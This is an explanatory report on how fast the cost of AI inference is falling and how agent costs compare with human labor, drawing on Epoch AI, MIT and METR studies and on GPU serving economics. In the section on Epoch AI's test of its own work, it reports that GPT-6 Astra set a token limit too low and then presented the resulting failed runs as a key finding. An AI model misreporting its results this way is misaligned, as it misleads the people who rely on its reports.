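| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | 13 | 1.6 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the first column as a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. The rates for all models are lower, which they attribute to developers who aim for speed or for abilities that these benchmarks don't test. The filter also contributes to the gap. It removes models that are worse value than an earlier one, but not models that are worse value than a later one, so expensive early models stay in the sample while equally expensive late ones drop out. The filtered rate is appropriate for a customer who always switches to the best-value model, but it overstates the fall for anyone else.

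These rates are mostly well below those of Cottier and colleagues. Besides counting tokens, the MIT study begins a year later, after some of the steepest early price cuts, and includes almost ten times as many models per benchmark. *Cost-of-Pass*, an earlier study by Erol, El and colleagues (2025), estimated the cost of a correct answer. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another, so the measured rate evidently depends as much on the benchmark as on the method.

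### Algorithms, hardware and competition

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much competition, cheaper hardware and algorithmic progress each contributed to the fall in costs, as factors that multiply together. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep hosts' prices close to their costs. Among good-value open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year, compared with 5.3-fold for all good-value models. They attribute the difference, a factor of 1.15, to competition reducing the margins on closed models. They then divided the 4.6 by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware and attributed the rest to algorithmic progress.

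| Benchmark | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.15 | 1.43 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Mock AIME | 2.5 | 1.43 | 3.3 | 11.7 |

"Algorithms" here covers everything the other two factors don't explain. It includes better training data, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token.

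The estimate of about threefold a year is less solid than its agreement across two benchmarks suggests, because it depends on the filter and on a debatable hardware factor. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have produced. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, but the title of the source they cite refers to performance per dollar rising by 30%. Dividing by 1.3 to reflect this would raise the algorithmic factor to about 3.5.

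The competition factor is the least certain of the three. The intervals for open-weight and all models overlap on both benchmarks, so the true factor could be 1. If closed developers improved their algorithms faster than open ones, the factor would also include that extra progress. Prices alone also cannot show how much of the fall investors paid for by covering the companies' losses.

### Falling fastest at first

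In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) again used score thresholds, but measured the price of whole answers. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score, they looked for the cheapest way to reach it at any time since 2023. This could mean using a different model, a lower reasoning setting on the same model or a smaller token budget.

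On average, the cost of reaching a given score fell by 47% a quarter. At that rate, the cost after a year is 7.9% of what it was, or about a thirteenth. Small differences in the quarterly rate compound into large ones over a year. Costs fell by 39% to 43% a quarter on games and puzzles, or 7- to 10-fold a year, and by 50% to 52% a quarter on mathematics, or 16- to 19-fold a year.

The rate also depends on how long ago models first reached the score. Costs fall by 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year. Two years later they fall by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), who summarize the study in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest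 range of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

Release schedules probably exaggerate the early drop in cost. Developers often sell a large model and a cheaper, small one from the same generation. If the large one comes out a week before the small one and both reach a new score, the cost of reaching that score falls sharply in the first week. If they come out together, the small model sets the starting price and the data contain no such drop.

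Costs on individual benchmarks don't fall smoothly either. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast...* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. But Epoch AI's February article found that the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath had already fallen threefold between April and December 2025. An average over five benchmarks and three years is therefore a poor guide to what a particular task will cost next quarter.

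Roodman and Bye put the 13-fold rate at four times the rate for DNA sequencing and 18 times the rate for lithium batteries. But two models with the same test score may differ a great deal in other work, whereas a kilowatt-hour of battery storage is the same product from one decade to the next.

### The best score costs more each year

Record scores became more expensive to reach even as the cost of matching older scores fell. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark and found that it rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The evidence is thin, with seven record-holders on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks. But the increase is consistent with other figures in the paper, such as the $3,000 per task that OpenAI spent running a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

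The two trends are compatible because a new record often takes far more computation than the previous one. If computation becomes 10 times cheaper but the next record takes 100 times as much of it, that record costs 10 times as much.

Some apparent progress in AI therefore comes from spending more. Among good-value models, GPQA Diamond scores rose by 1.30 logits a year, but by only 0.68 when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the run constant. Holding cost constant made less difference on SWE-bench Verified, where the yearly gain fell from 1.10 to 0.89 logits, and on Mock AIME, where it fell from 2.6 to 2.2. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, helped most with mathematics and coding and did not directly make the models more expensive to run.

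People with large budgets therefore get the newest abilities first, and everyone else gets them later. By then, the cheapest supplier may be an open-weight developer, which cannot cut users off. In November 2025, most of the best-value models on GPQA Diamond at low and middle costs were open-weight, while closed models had the highest scores. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear because leading developers keep making their own models cheaper. That may be true of the threat to those developers' sales, but a user they have banned needs only an open-weight model that is good enough for the user's purpose.

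### A 725-fold fall in 18 months

In their Epoch AI study, Roodman and Bye write that OpenAI released o3 on January 31, 2025, and that it could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop in cost.

The name or the date must be wrong. Another Epoch AI table dates o3 to April 16, 2025. The model that OpenAI released on January 31 was o3-mini, which Zhu's price data include starting in February. If the score and cost belong to o3-mini, only the name is wrong. If they belong to o3, the fall took about 15 months and was even faster than the example suggests.

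The final figure also seems to depend on a single price cut. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on July 30, 2026, one day short of 18 months after January 31, 2025. At the new price of $1.20 per million output tokens, $0.0004 buys at most 333 tokens. At the launch price of $6, which Artificial Analysis recorded on July 9, it buys at most 67, hardly enough for any reasoning, so Epoch AI almost certainly used the lower price. Three weeks earlier, the same answers would have cost about $0.002, and the fall would have been 145-fold.

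The price cut was real, so 725-fold fairly describes the fall in the cost of reaching this score on this benchmark. That is about 83-fold a year. The fall wasn't typical, since the study's average rate would have produced a 46-fold fall over the same 18 months.

### Evidence from coding benchmarks

None of the five benchmarks in the Epoch AI study tests programming. The most relevant figure for coding agents is the MIT estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which is also the least certain. Gundlach and colleagues had 21 data points from 19 models, of which 13 passed the filter. Their interval for the yearly change in cost runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly half, so they acknowledge that the data are consistent with no progress.

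The SWE-bench figure is harder to interpret for two reasons. Cached tokens make up a significant part of the cost, but there is no archive of past cache prices, so the study applied current ones to every date. Epoch AI had also tested almost no open-weight models on the benchmark, which rules out the comparison that Gundlach and colleagues used to separate technical progress from competition.

Smaller coding tasks provide clearer evidence that costs have fallen. WeirdML consists of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. For each one, a model writes code, sees how well it worked and can revise it, with five attempts in all. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per task. By August 2025, Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, could match its score for 0.14 cents per task, about 430 times less. At a constant rate over those 26 months, the cost would have fallen 16-fold each year.

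An ordinary regression across all WeirdML scores from 5% to 55% gives a faster rate, with costs halving every 2.4 months, or falling 33-fold a year. Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, gives almost the same result, a 31-fold drop a year. But the Aider data cover only about a year and leave out many small, cheap models.

Both rates depend on the type of regression. Ordinary regression treats all the scatter around the line as error in the costs. Treating some of it as error in the dates makes the fitted line steeper. One reasonable regression that does this gives a 65-fold yearly fall for WeirdML and a 365-fold yearly fall for Aider Polyglot, compared with 31-fold for Aider Polyglot under ordinary regression. The Aider Polyglot data therefore support the claim that costs fell quickly, but not a precise rate.

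All of this evidence ends in 2025, before the price changes of 2026. It also comes mostly from short exercises, in which a model has little earlier text to reread. Costs for a 50-step session may have changed quite differently.

### How 13-fold and 40% can both be right

Expressing the estimates in the same units makes the disagreement easier to see.

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
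|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, hedonic index | Tokens, all models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (40%) |
| Zhu, cheapest capable model | Tokens, lowest price | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.6- to 2.3-fold (37% to 57%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | Benchmark runs, good-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3-fold (81%) |
| Emberson and Roodman, five benchmarks | Answers, lowest cost | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold (92%) |
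| WeirdML, ordinary regression | Coding tasks, lowest cost | 2023 to 2025 | 33-fold (97%) |
| Cottier and colleagues, GPT-4's GPQA score | Tokens, lowest price | March 2023 to December 2024 | 40-fold (98%) |

Part of the gap between Zhu and Epoch AI arises because Zhu looks at the whole market and Epoch AI looks at the cheapest seller. Suppose three equally capable models cost $10, $8 and $6. A fourth, just as capable, arrives at 60 cents, and the others keep their prices. The lowest price falls tenfold, but the average (again a geometric mean) falls by only 47%, from $7.83 to $4.12. The tenfold fall applies to customers who switch at once, and the 47% fall applies to the range of prices on offer.

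Lower prices per token explain only part of the 13-fold fall. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability. With the level set at the median for January 2025, that price fell by 37% a year. With the level set higher, above three quarters of the models, it fell by 57% a year, though uncertainty in the capability scores means the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 77%. Even a 77% fall would be only about a 4-fold reduction.

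The number of tokens per answer probably matters more. On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. The total cost fell only threefold, so each output token cost nearly three times as much. An index of token prices would have shown an increase, unless it adjusted enough for GPT-5.2's greater capability. The threshold method shows a large fall because customers can buy a stronger model and run it with less reasoning.

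A rough calculation suggests that using fewer tokens per answer could account for the gap between the fall in token prices and the fall in cost. If the lowest token price for capable models fell 2.3-fold a year, tokens per answer would have to fall 5.6-fold a year for the cost to fall 13-fold. On FrontierMath, tokens per answer fell 8.6-fold in eight months. But that figure is for one score on one benchmark, and agents that have to read files and run tests can't shorten their work as easily as a model answering a question.

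The studies also cover different periods, but it is unclear how much this contributes to the difference in their results. The Epoch AI data include 2023 and 2024, when GPT-4-level performance became very cheap, while Zhu's main window includes the first half of 2026, when the hedonic index was flat. But when Zhu extended the analysis back to February 2024, using a different form of the index, the annual fall was smaller, at about 23%, and its interval included zero. If period were the main explanation, adding most of 2024 should have made the fall larger.

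The age of the thresholds may matter too. The Epoch AI study found that costs fall fastest for new scores and slowest for scores that models passed long ago, and its average includes both. A median model of January 2025 was well behind the best models of its time, so better models had already passed its score.

The figure of 13-fold a year is more relevant to a developer who needs a fixed standard of work and tests new models every few months. If a company stays with one supplier or sends its agents increasingly long prompts, its costs will follow token prices more closely.

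### What a benchmark score leaves out

A model that scores 75% on GPQA Diamond gets one question in four wrong, and a user without an answer key has to find out which. If checking costs $1 of someone's time per question, the total cost per question in the 725-fold example falls by 23%, from $1.30 to just over $1.00. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary said that open-ended work also requires retries, supporting software and a person to approve the result, and that the full cost probably falls much more slowly.

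Retries alone don't necessarily change the trend. At a success rate of 75%, a correct answer costs a third more than an attempt for both the January 2025 model and Luna. But the comparison is misleading if the cheaper model matches the older one on the benchmark and fails more often in real use. Epoch AI's February article gives a reason to expect this, since small models distilled from larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Some of the measured fall in cost may therefore reflect a fall in quality that the score doesn't show.

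Contamination has a similar effect, especially on the threshold method. A small model trained on the test questions is only one listing among hundreds in a hedonic index, but in a threshold study it may be the cheapest model to reach the score. Its price is then recorded as the cost of reaching that score until a cheaper model does so. The same can happen when a model reaches the score by luck or its price is recorded incorrectly.

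Contamination may well inflate the rates, but it is unlikely to account for most of a 430-fold fall. WeirdML's problems are deliberately unusual, so memorized solutions should help less than they do on a popular exam, yet the cost of reaching a fixed score on it still fell 16- to 33-fold a year.

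## The cost of finished tasks compared with human labor

To compare a coding agent's cost with a programmer's, a company needs to know how long people take to do the same tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has measured this for more than a hundred software tasks. When a frontier model completes a task near the limit of its ability, the tokens cost about 3% of what a person would charge, though checking the result can cost far more than the tokens.

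### How METR times people and agents

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions as the agents. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

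logit(success rate) = a − b × log(human time)

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which its success rate falls to 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. They found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people.

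Comparing costs also requires a wage and a token price. At $120 an hour, a two-hour task costs $240 in human labor. An agent that finishes it with a million tokens, at an average of $5 per million, costs $5, or about 2% as much.

### Ord's hourly cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used METR's data to examine whether this percentage is rising. If models can do tasks three times as long each year but those tasks cost ten times as much, each new model is a worse bargain compared with a person.

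METR's total spending was no help, because METR often keeps a model running well past the point where extra spending improves its results. Ord instead used a METR chart of the time horizon each model would have at different spending limits, where a run that goes over the limit counts as a failure. From this he calculated

hourly cost = spending limit per task ÷ time horizon at that limit

As the limit rises, each model's horizon grows quickly at first and then levels off. Ord calls the point with the lowest hourly cost the "sweet spot". At the "saturation point", a 10% higher limit extends the horizon by only 1%. He admits that this cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but the saturation point is closer than the sweet spot to what METR's headline figures measure, which is the best a model can do at any price.

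| | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | not given |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 (start of its plateau) |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |

GPT-5's figures correspond to spending limits of about $10 and $240 per task, so making the horizon 2.7 times as long took about 25 times the budget. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord found "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, part of METR's trend came from unsustainable spending, and practical use would fall increasingly behind the trend.

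The chart covers only a few models. Ord compared their costs with their horizons and left a comparison with release dates for later work. The highest costs are all for OpenAI's reasoning models. METR estimated these costs from the prices of o1, an older and particularly expensive model, so Ord warned against relying on them.

### A reply based on individual runs

A 2026 reply to Ord uses METR's records of individual runs. For each model, it selects completed tasks close in length to the model's time horizon (0.79 to 1.29 times as long), then divides the estimated token cost of each run by the cost of human labor on the same task. For current frontier models, the typical ratio was about 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

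If higher spending were driving the growth in horizons, a cap on spending should slow that growth. The author tested this with an "affordable" horizon, the longest task for which

P(success) × P(cost within the cap, given success) ≥ 50%

Since 2024, this horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cost cap and with caps of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 of human cost. A cap does shorten the horizon. At 1/32 (3.1%), roughly half of a typical frontier model's successes near its horizon would exceed the cap.

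### Two prices for the same GPT-5 task

The median cost of the one- to two-hour tasks that GPT-5 completed was $1.29, but it needs a spending limit above $10 to have a time horizon in that range. For a 90-minute task, the median cost works out to 86 cents an hour and the spending limit to more than $6.67 an hour.

Both figures can be right, because most successful runs stop well below the limit. The limit has to be high because METR fits one curve to tasks of every length. To raise the fitted success rate at two hours to 50%, GPT-5 also has to complete some tasks of four hours or more, which cost much more. Ord's formula in effect divides the cost of a long task by the length of a shorter one. According to the reply, the formula gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times as high as the median for successful runs.

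The $1.29 leaves out failed attempts. Suppose GPT-5 completes half of its 90-minute tasks and spends $10 on each failure. Each success then costs about $11.29, or 6% of the $180 a person would cost. In the reply, including failed runs raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but hardly changed it for most other models, and there was still no upward trend.

Ord's claim that some agents cost nearly as much as people therefore looks wrong. Even his own formula gives only $5 to $59 an hour with newer data and prices. The larger dataset also doesn't support his claim that hourly costs are rising. His point about diminishing returns does hold up, since each model gains less and less from extra spending and its longest tasks need budgets far above the typical cost.

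The 3% figure may be skewed because METR stops runs at a token limit. A task that a model could have completed at great expense may count as a failure, so the recorded successes are probably cheaper than average. The author therefore relies more on the trend than on the figure itself. METR also ran different models in different harnesses, which affects how many tokens they use, though the effect would have to be severalfold to change the trend.

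Token prices are another source of error. The cost estimates multiply METR's single token count for each run by the average of the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter. If that count included all the text an agent re-reads, this method would put the earlier 50-step session at $109 on Fable 5, when it costs $6.50. The estimates were reasonably close for a few runs whose exact cost METR had recorded, so the counts probably leave out most of the re-reading.

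The human cost in the ratio is uncertain too. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the contractors start each task without the background an employee would have. If someone who knew the code needed a third of the time, the ratio would rise from 3% to 9%.

Ord does not appear to have answered the reply directly. In February 2026, he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that METR's horizons might well keep growing, partly through higher spending, and that he expected an appreciable slowdown to start in 2027 rather than 2026. METR may struggle to test that prediction because its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November, also states in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

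### Work on which people are still cheaper

Diminishing returns matter most on open-ended problems. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contributors had cut the training time to about 86 seconds by March 2026. In July, METR (2026) estimated from interviews with two contributors that each further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

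METR then had agents work on the same code and calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is better value. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did, although METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' contributions.

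In most runs, computing time for experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. Even if tokens accounted for all the rest, halving their price would have cut the total by only 5% to 15%. METR expects a more efficient setup would run fewer experiments, but doubts it would find larger improvements.

People can also work with agents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a training script, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the other group achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, Fable 5 saved about $540 of a person's time, and the remaining 4.4 hours cost about $660.

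### How long a high price lasts

Jean-Stanislas Denain answered a related essay by Ord in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. He agrees that the hardest tasks often need long reasoning. Customers pay for that reasoning on every use, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users. But he argues that the reasoning cost is temporary for any fixed level of ability. All the models in Ord's comparison were among the best when they came out, so Ord measured each ability when it was new and expensive.

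Denain estimates that distillation, shorter reasoning and better chips together lower the price very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. He adds that the decline may slow, since a capable agent probably has a minimum size.

If an ability starts out more expensive than human labor, the time until it costs the same is

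years = log(initial cost ÷ human cost) ÷ log(yearly fall)

Even Ord's figure of $350 an hour for o3 would fall to $120 within six to eight months. An ability that started at ten times human cost would take 12 to 17 months to reach human cost. Ord also expects costs to come down after a wait, but he predicts that practical use will fall further and further behind. That would require each new ability to start at a higher multiple of human cost than the last, and there is no such trend in the data on individual runs.

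### Adding the cost of checking

METR can score its tasks automatically, but in most jobs someone has to check the work. In a July note on ways to measure AI ability, METR (2026) points to GDPval, a set of professional tasks whose cost measures include expert review and human rework. If a reviewer checks every attempt, and the agent tries again after each rejection,

cost per accepted result = (attempt cost + review cost) ÷ success rate

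Suppose GPT-5 attempts a 90-minute task for $1.29 and succeeds half the time, and a reviewer paid $120 an hour spends 15 minutes on each attempt. An accepted result then costs $62.58 on average, and tokens make up 4% of that.

| | Attempt | Review | Success rate | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1.29 | $30 | 50% | $62.58 |
| Tokens 90% cheaper | $0.13 | $30 | 50% | $60.26 |
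| Five-minute review | $1.29 | $10 | 50% | $22.58 |
| Better model at ten times the token cost | $12.90 | $30 | 80% | $53.63 |
| Automatic tests replace the reviewer | $1.29 | $0 | 50% | $2.58 |

Cutting the token bill by 90% lowers the cost of a finished task by less than 4%. A model that costs ten times as much per attempt can be worth the money if it fails less often. The largest saving comes from automatic tests, which are common in software but rare in most other work.

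A retry is less likely to succeed than a first attempt. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In a hypothetical set of 120 such tasks, 40 of each kind, the success rate on the mixed ones is 50%. The first round of attempts completes 60 tasks, at $62.58 each. Of the remaining 60, 40 are hopeless, so a second round completes only 10. Each of those 10 costs $188, more than the $180 a person would cost, even though the tokens for each cost less than $8.

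It is therefore better to let the agent try once and give the failures to a person. On average, each task then costs

attempt cost + review cost + (1 − success rate) × human cost

or $121.29, a saving of about a third. The agent is worth trying only when the attempt and the review together cost less than the success rate times the human cost, which here is $90. If the review takes 45 minutes, the agent saves nothing even when tokens are free.

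Reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss one in ten bad results, and each miss does $500 of damage on top of the cost of redoing the work, the average cost per task rises by $25, which would cut the saving by more than 40%.

Success rates are much lower than 50% on professional work judged by people. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an agent's work on real freelance projects with that of a paid professional. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. At Fable 5's success rate, a client who could hire a freelancer for $600 should spend no more than about $95 on having the model attempt the project and reviewing the result.

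Fable 5 had the best results on another benchmark, which had 91 office tasks, but fully solved only 3% of them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. It cost over $31 per task, or more than $1,000 per full solution. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 4 cents per task. The stronger models' mistakes were also harder to spot, because these models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a person would find only by comparing several documents. Each review may therefore take longer as models improve.

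### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its employees' jobs. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. It adds that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these results if an employee had submitted it.

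Only a careful reviewer would find some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. To correct this, the reviewer would have to trace the missing answers to the setting, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusions. That could take nearly as long as doing the job from scratch, and the API bill would not include the cost of the reviewer's time.

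*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's own index of general capability. The tasks were few and came from one research organization. In the October round, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment.

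Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. A basic chart is also quick to check, so tokens make up a larger share of the total cost than they do for a research experiment.

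## Why suppliers can charge less: cost models and company accounts

A supplier can cut prices because its models have become cheaper to run, or because it accepts a smaller profit or a loss. Customers save the same amount either way, but a price that depends on investors' money may go back up. The savings OpenAI published in July 2026 would account for a price cut of about 30%, but OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Even so, API prices probably cover the cost of running the models, including at companies that lose money overall.

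### Sharing a chip among users

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates what it costs to run a model on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most providers use. To produce a token, a GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory and do about two arithmetic operations with each one. It can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. If the GPU produces a token for each of b users at once, it reads the parameters only once for all of them, but the arithmetic grows with b:

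time per token = max(size of parameters ÷ memory speed, 2 × number of parameters × b ÷ arithmetic speed)

cost per token = time per token × rental price ÷ b

One example is Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each on a single Nvidia H100. Erdil assumes this GPU has a practical memory speed of about 2.5 terabytes per second, performs 1.4 quadrillion arithmetic operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Reading the parameters takes 28 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes 0.1 milliseconds per user.

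| Users at once | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 ms | 35 | $15.71 |
| 16 | 28 ms | 35 | $0.98 |
| 100 | 28 ms | 35 | $0.16 |
| 283 | 28 ms | 35 | $0.056 |
| 600 | 60 ms | 17 | $0.056 |

Up to 283 users, each new user lowers the cost for everyone without slowing anyone down, because most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity would otherwise sit idle. Beyond 283, each new user makes everyone wait longer and no longer lowers the cost.

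Real savings are smaller because the calculation leaves out the memory that each user's text takes up, and this GPU has only 10 gigabytes to spare after loading the model. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment on other hardware in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost by a factor of 2.6, while the formula predicts a factor of 6. The provider also needs enough customers sending requests at the same time, which is easier for a popular API than for a company running its own server.

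### Paying for speed

A provider can make a model faster by dividing it among several GPUs, so that each has less data to read. But the GPUs then have to exchange results several times in every layer, and the resulting delays grow with the number of GPUs, so adding more eventually slows the model down. In Erdil's full model, Llama 3 70B runs fastest on 24 GPUs, at 189 tokens per second.

Few customers want to pay for the fastest setup. Erdil estimated how much they value speed from what providers offered, and found that the best compromise for this model was 107 tokens per second at 27 cents per million tokens. That is three times as fast as in the single-GPU example and about five times as expensive as its cheapest row. OpenAI offers a similar trade-off with its Fast mode, which it says runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

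Speculative decoding improves this tradeoff. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than generating a single token. If each proposed token has an 80% chance of being accepted, four proposals yield about three usable tokens per pass. Erdil calculates that this makes Llama 3 70B 66% faster at the same cost per token.

### Mixture-of-experts models need crowds

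Many recent models divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, including 8 of the 256 experts in each expert layer. Running 8 experts takes 1/32 of the arithmetic of running all 256.

The saving on memory is less dependable, because different users' tokens need different experts. If tokens choose experts independently and evenly, as Erdil assumes, b users together need this share of them:

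share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/32)ᵇ

Dividing the amount of reading by the number of users gives each user's share. The table compares it with an ordinary "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

| Users at once | Share of experts read | Reading per user | Reading per user, dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3.1% | 100% |
| 16 | 40% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 96% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
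| 1,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With 100 users, the memory advantage is gone. The model still needs 32 times less arithmetic, but the provider benefits from that only if it has enough users to keep the GPUs' arithmetic units busy. Yuan and Long (2026) estimate in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that an H100 needs about 148 simultaneous users for a dense model and about 4,700 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek addresses this by spreading the experts over 144 GPUs and sending all its traffic through them.

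Yuan and Long compare the cost of running DeepSeek-R1 at two scales. A server with eight H100s costs $350,000. With electricity, that comes to about $21 an hour over two years. When the server handles 16 users at 17 tokens per second each, a million tokens cost about $21. On a cluster of 96 GPUs with thousands of users, the same number of tokens costs 26 cents.

This 80-fold difference probably exaggerates the effect of scale. Yuan and Long's paper promotes a rival chip for small installations, so a high cost for small GPU servers supports its argument. The paper reports that the cost on the eight-GPU server can fall to $9.41 with 100 users, though each user then gets only 6 tokens per second. Erdil's simple formula implies that eight H100s could read the model, compressed to 400 gigabytes, in about 20 milliseconds, which would allow 50 tokens per second. The formula ignores communication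 between GPUs, but an eightfold difference in speed suggests that inefficient software also raised the cost.

Someone who runs a large open-weight model on a private server usually pays far more per token than customers of a busy hosting provider do.

### Long prompts

Agents' long prompts create a cost that suppliers cannot spread across more users. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results, known as the key-value cache, and it has to read this cache for the entire prompt each time it produces a token. Every user has a different prompt, so the GPU reads a separate cache for each user.

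Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, which caches about 360 kilobytes per token of text. With a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the GPU reads 36 gigabytes for each new token. If the GPU costs $2 an hour, this reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens, and serving more users at once doesn't lower that figure. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design as R1, compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, which cuts the cost to about $1. The prompt in the earlier 50-step coding session averages about 70,000 tokens, so the design of the cache can affect cost more than the number of parameters does.

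Cache reads are cheap because the provider saves the results of processing a prompt and reuses them in later requests. It still has to store the results and load them back into the GPU, but it doesn't have to recompute them.

Fresh input is cheaper to process than output because the GPU can work on many tokens of a prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. Erdil estimates that the GPU uses three to five times as much of its arithmetic capacity on input as on output. That ratio is close to the fivefold price difference between output and input on many current models.

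### Can efficiency explain an 80% cut?

The day before it cut Luna's price, OpenAI published *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), an account of how it had made its models cheaper to run. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the work itself. Sol's work on the low-level programs that run on the GPUs, which included rewriting them, reduced serving costs by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model for speculative decoding, which led to changes that made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

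If both gains applied in full, the cost would fall to 0.8 ÷ 1.15, or 70% of its earlier level. OpenAI would need four or five rounds of such improvements to cut costs by 80%. The figures also seem to describe Sol, whose price OpenAI left unchanged. They fit much better with the 20% price cut for Terra, the mid-sized model, and with Anthropic's 20% cut in input and output prices from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

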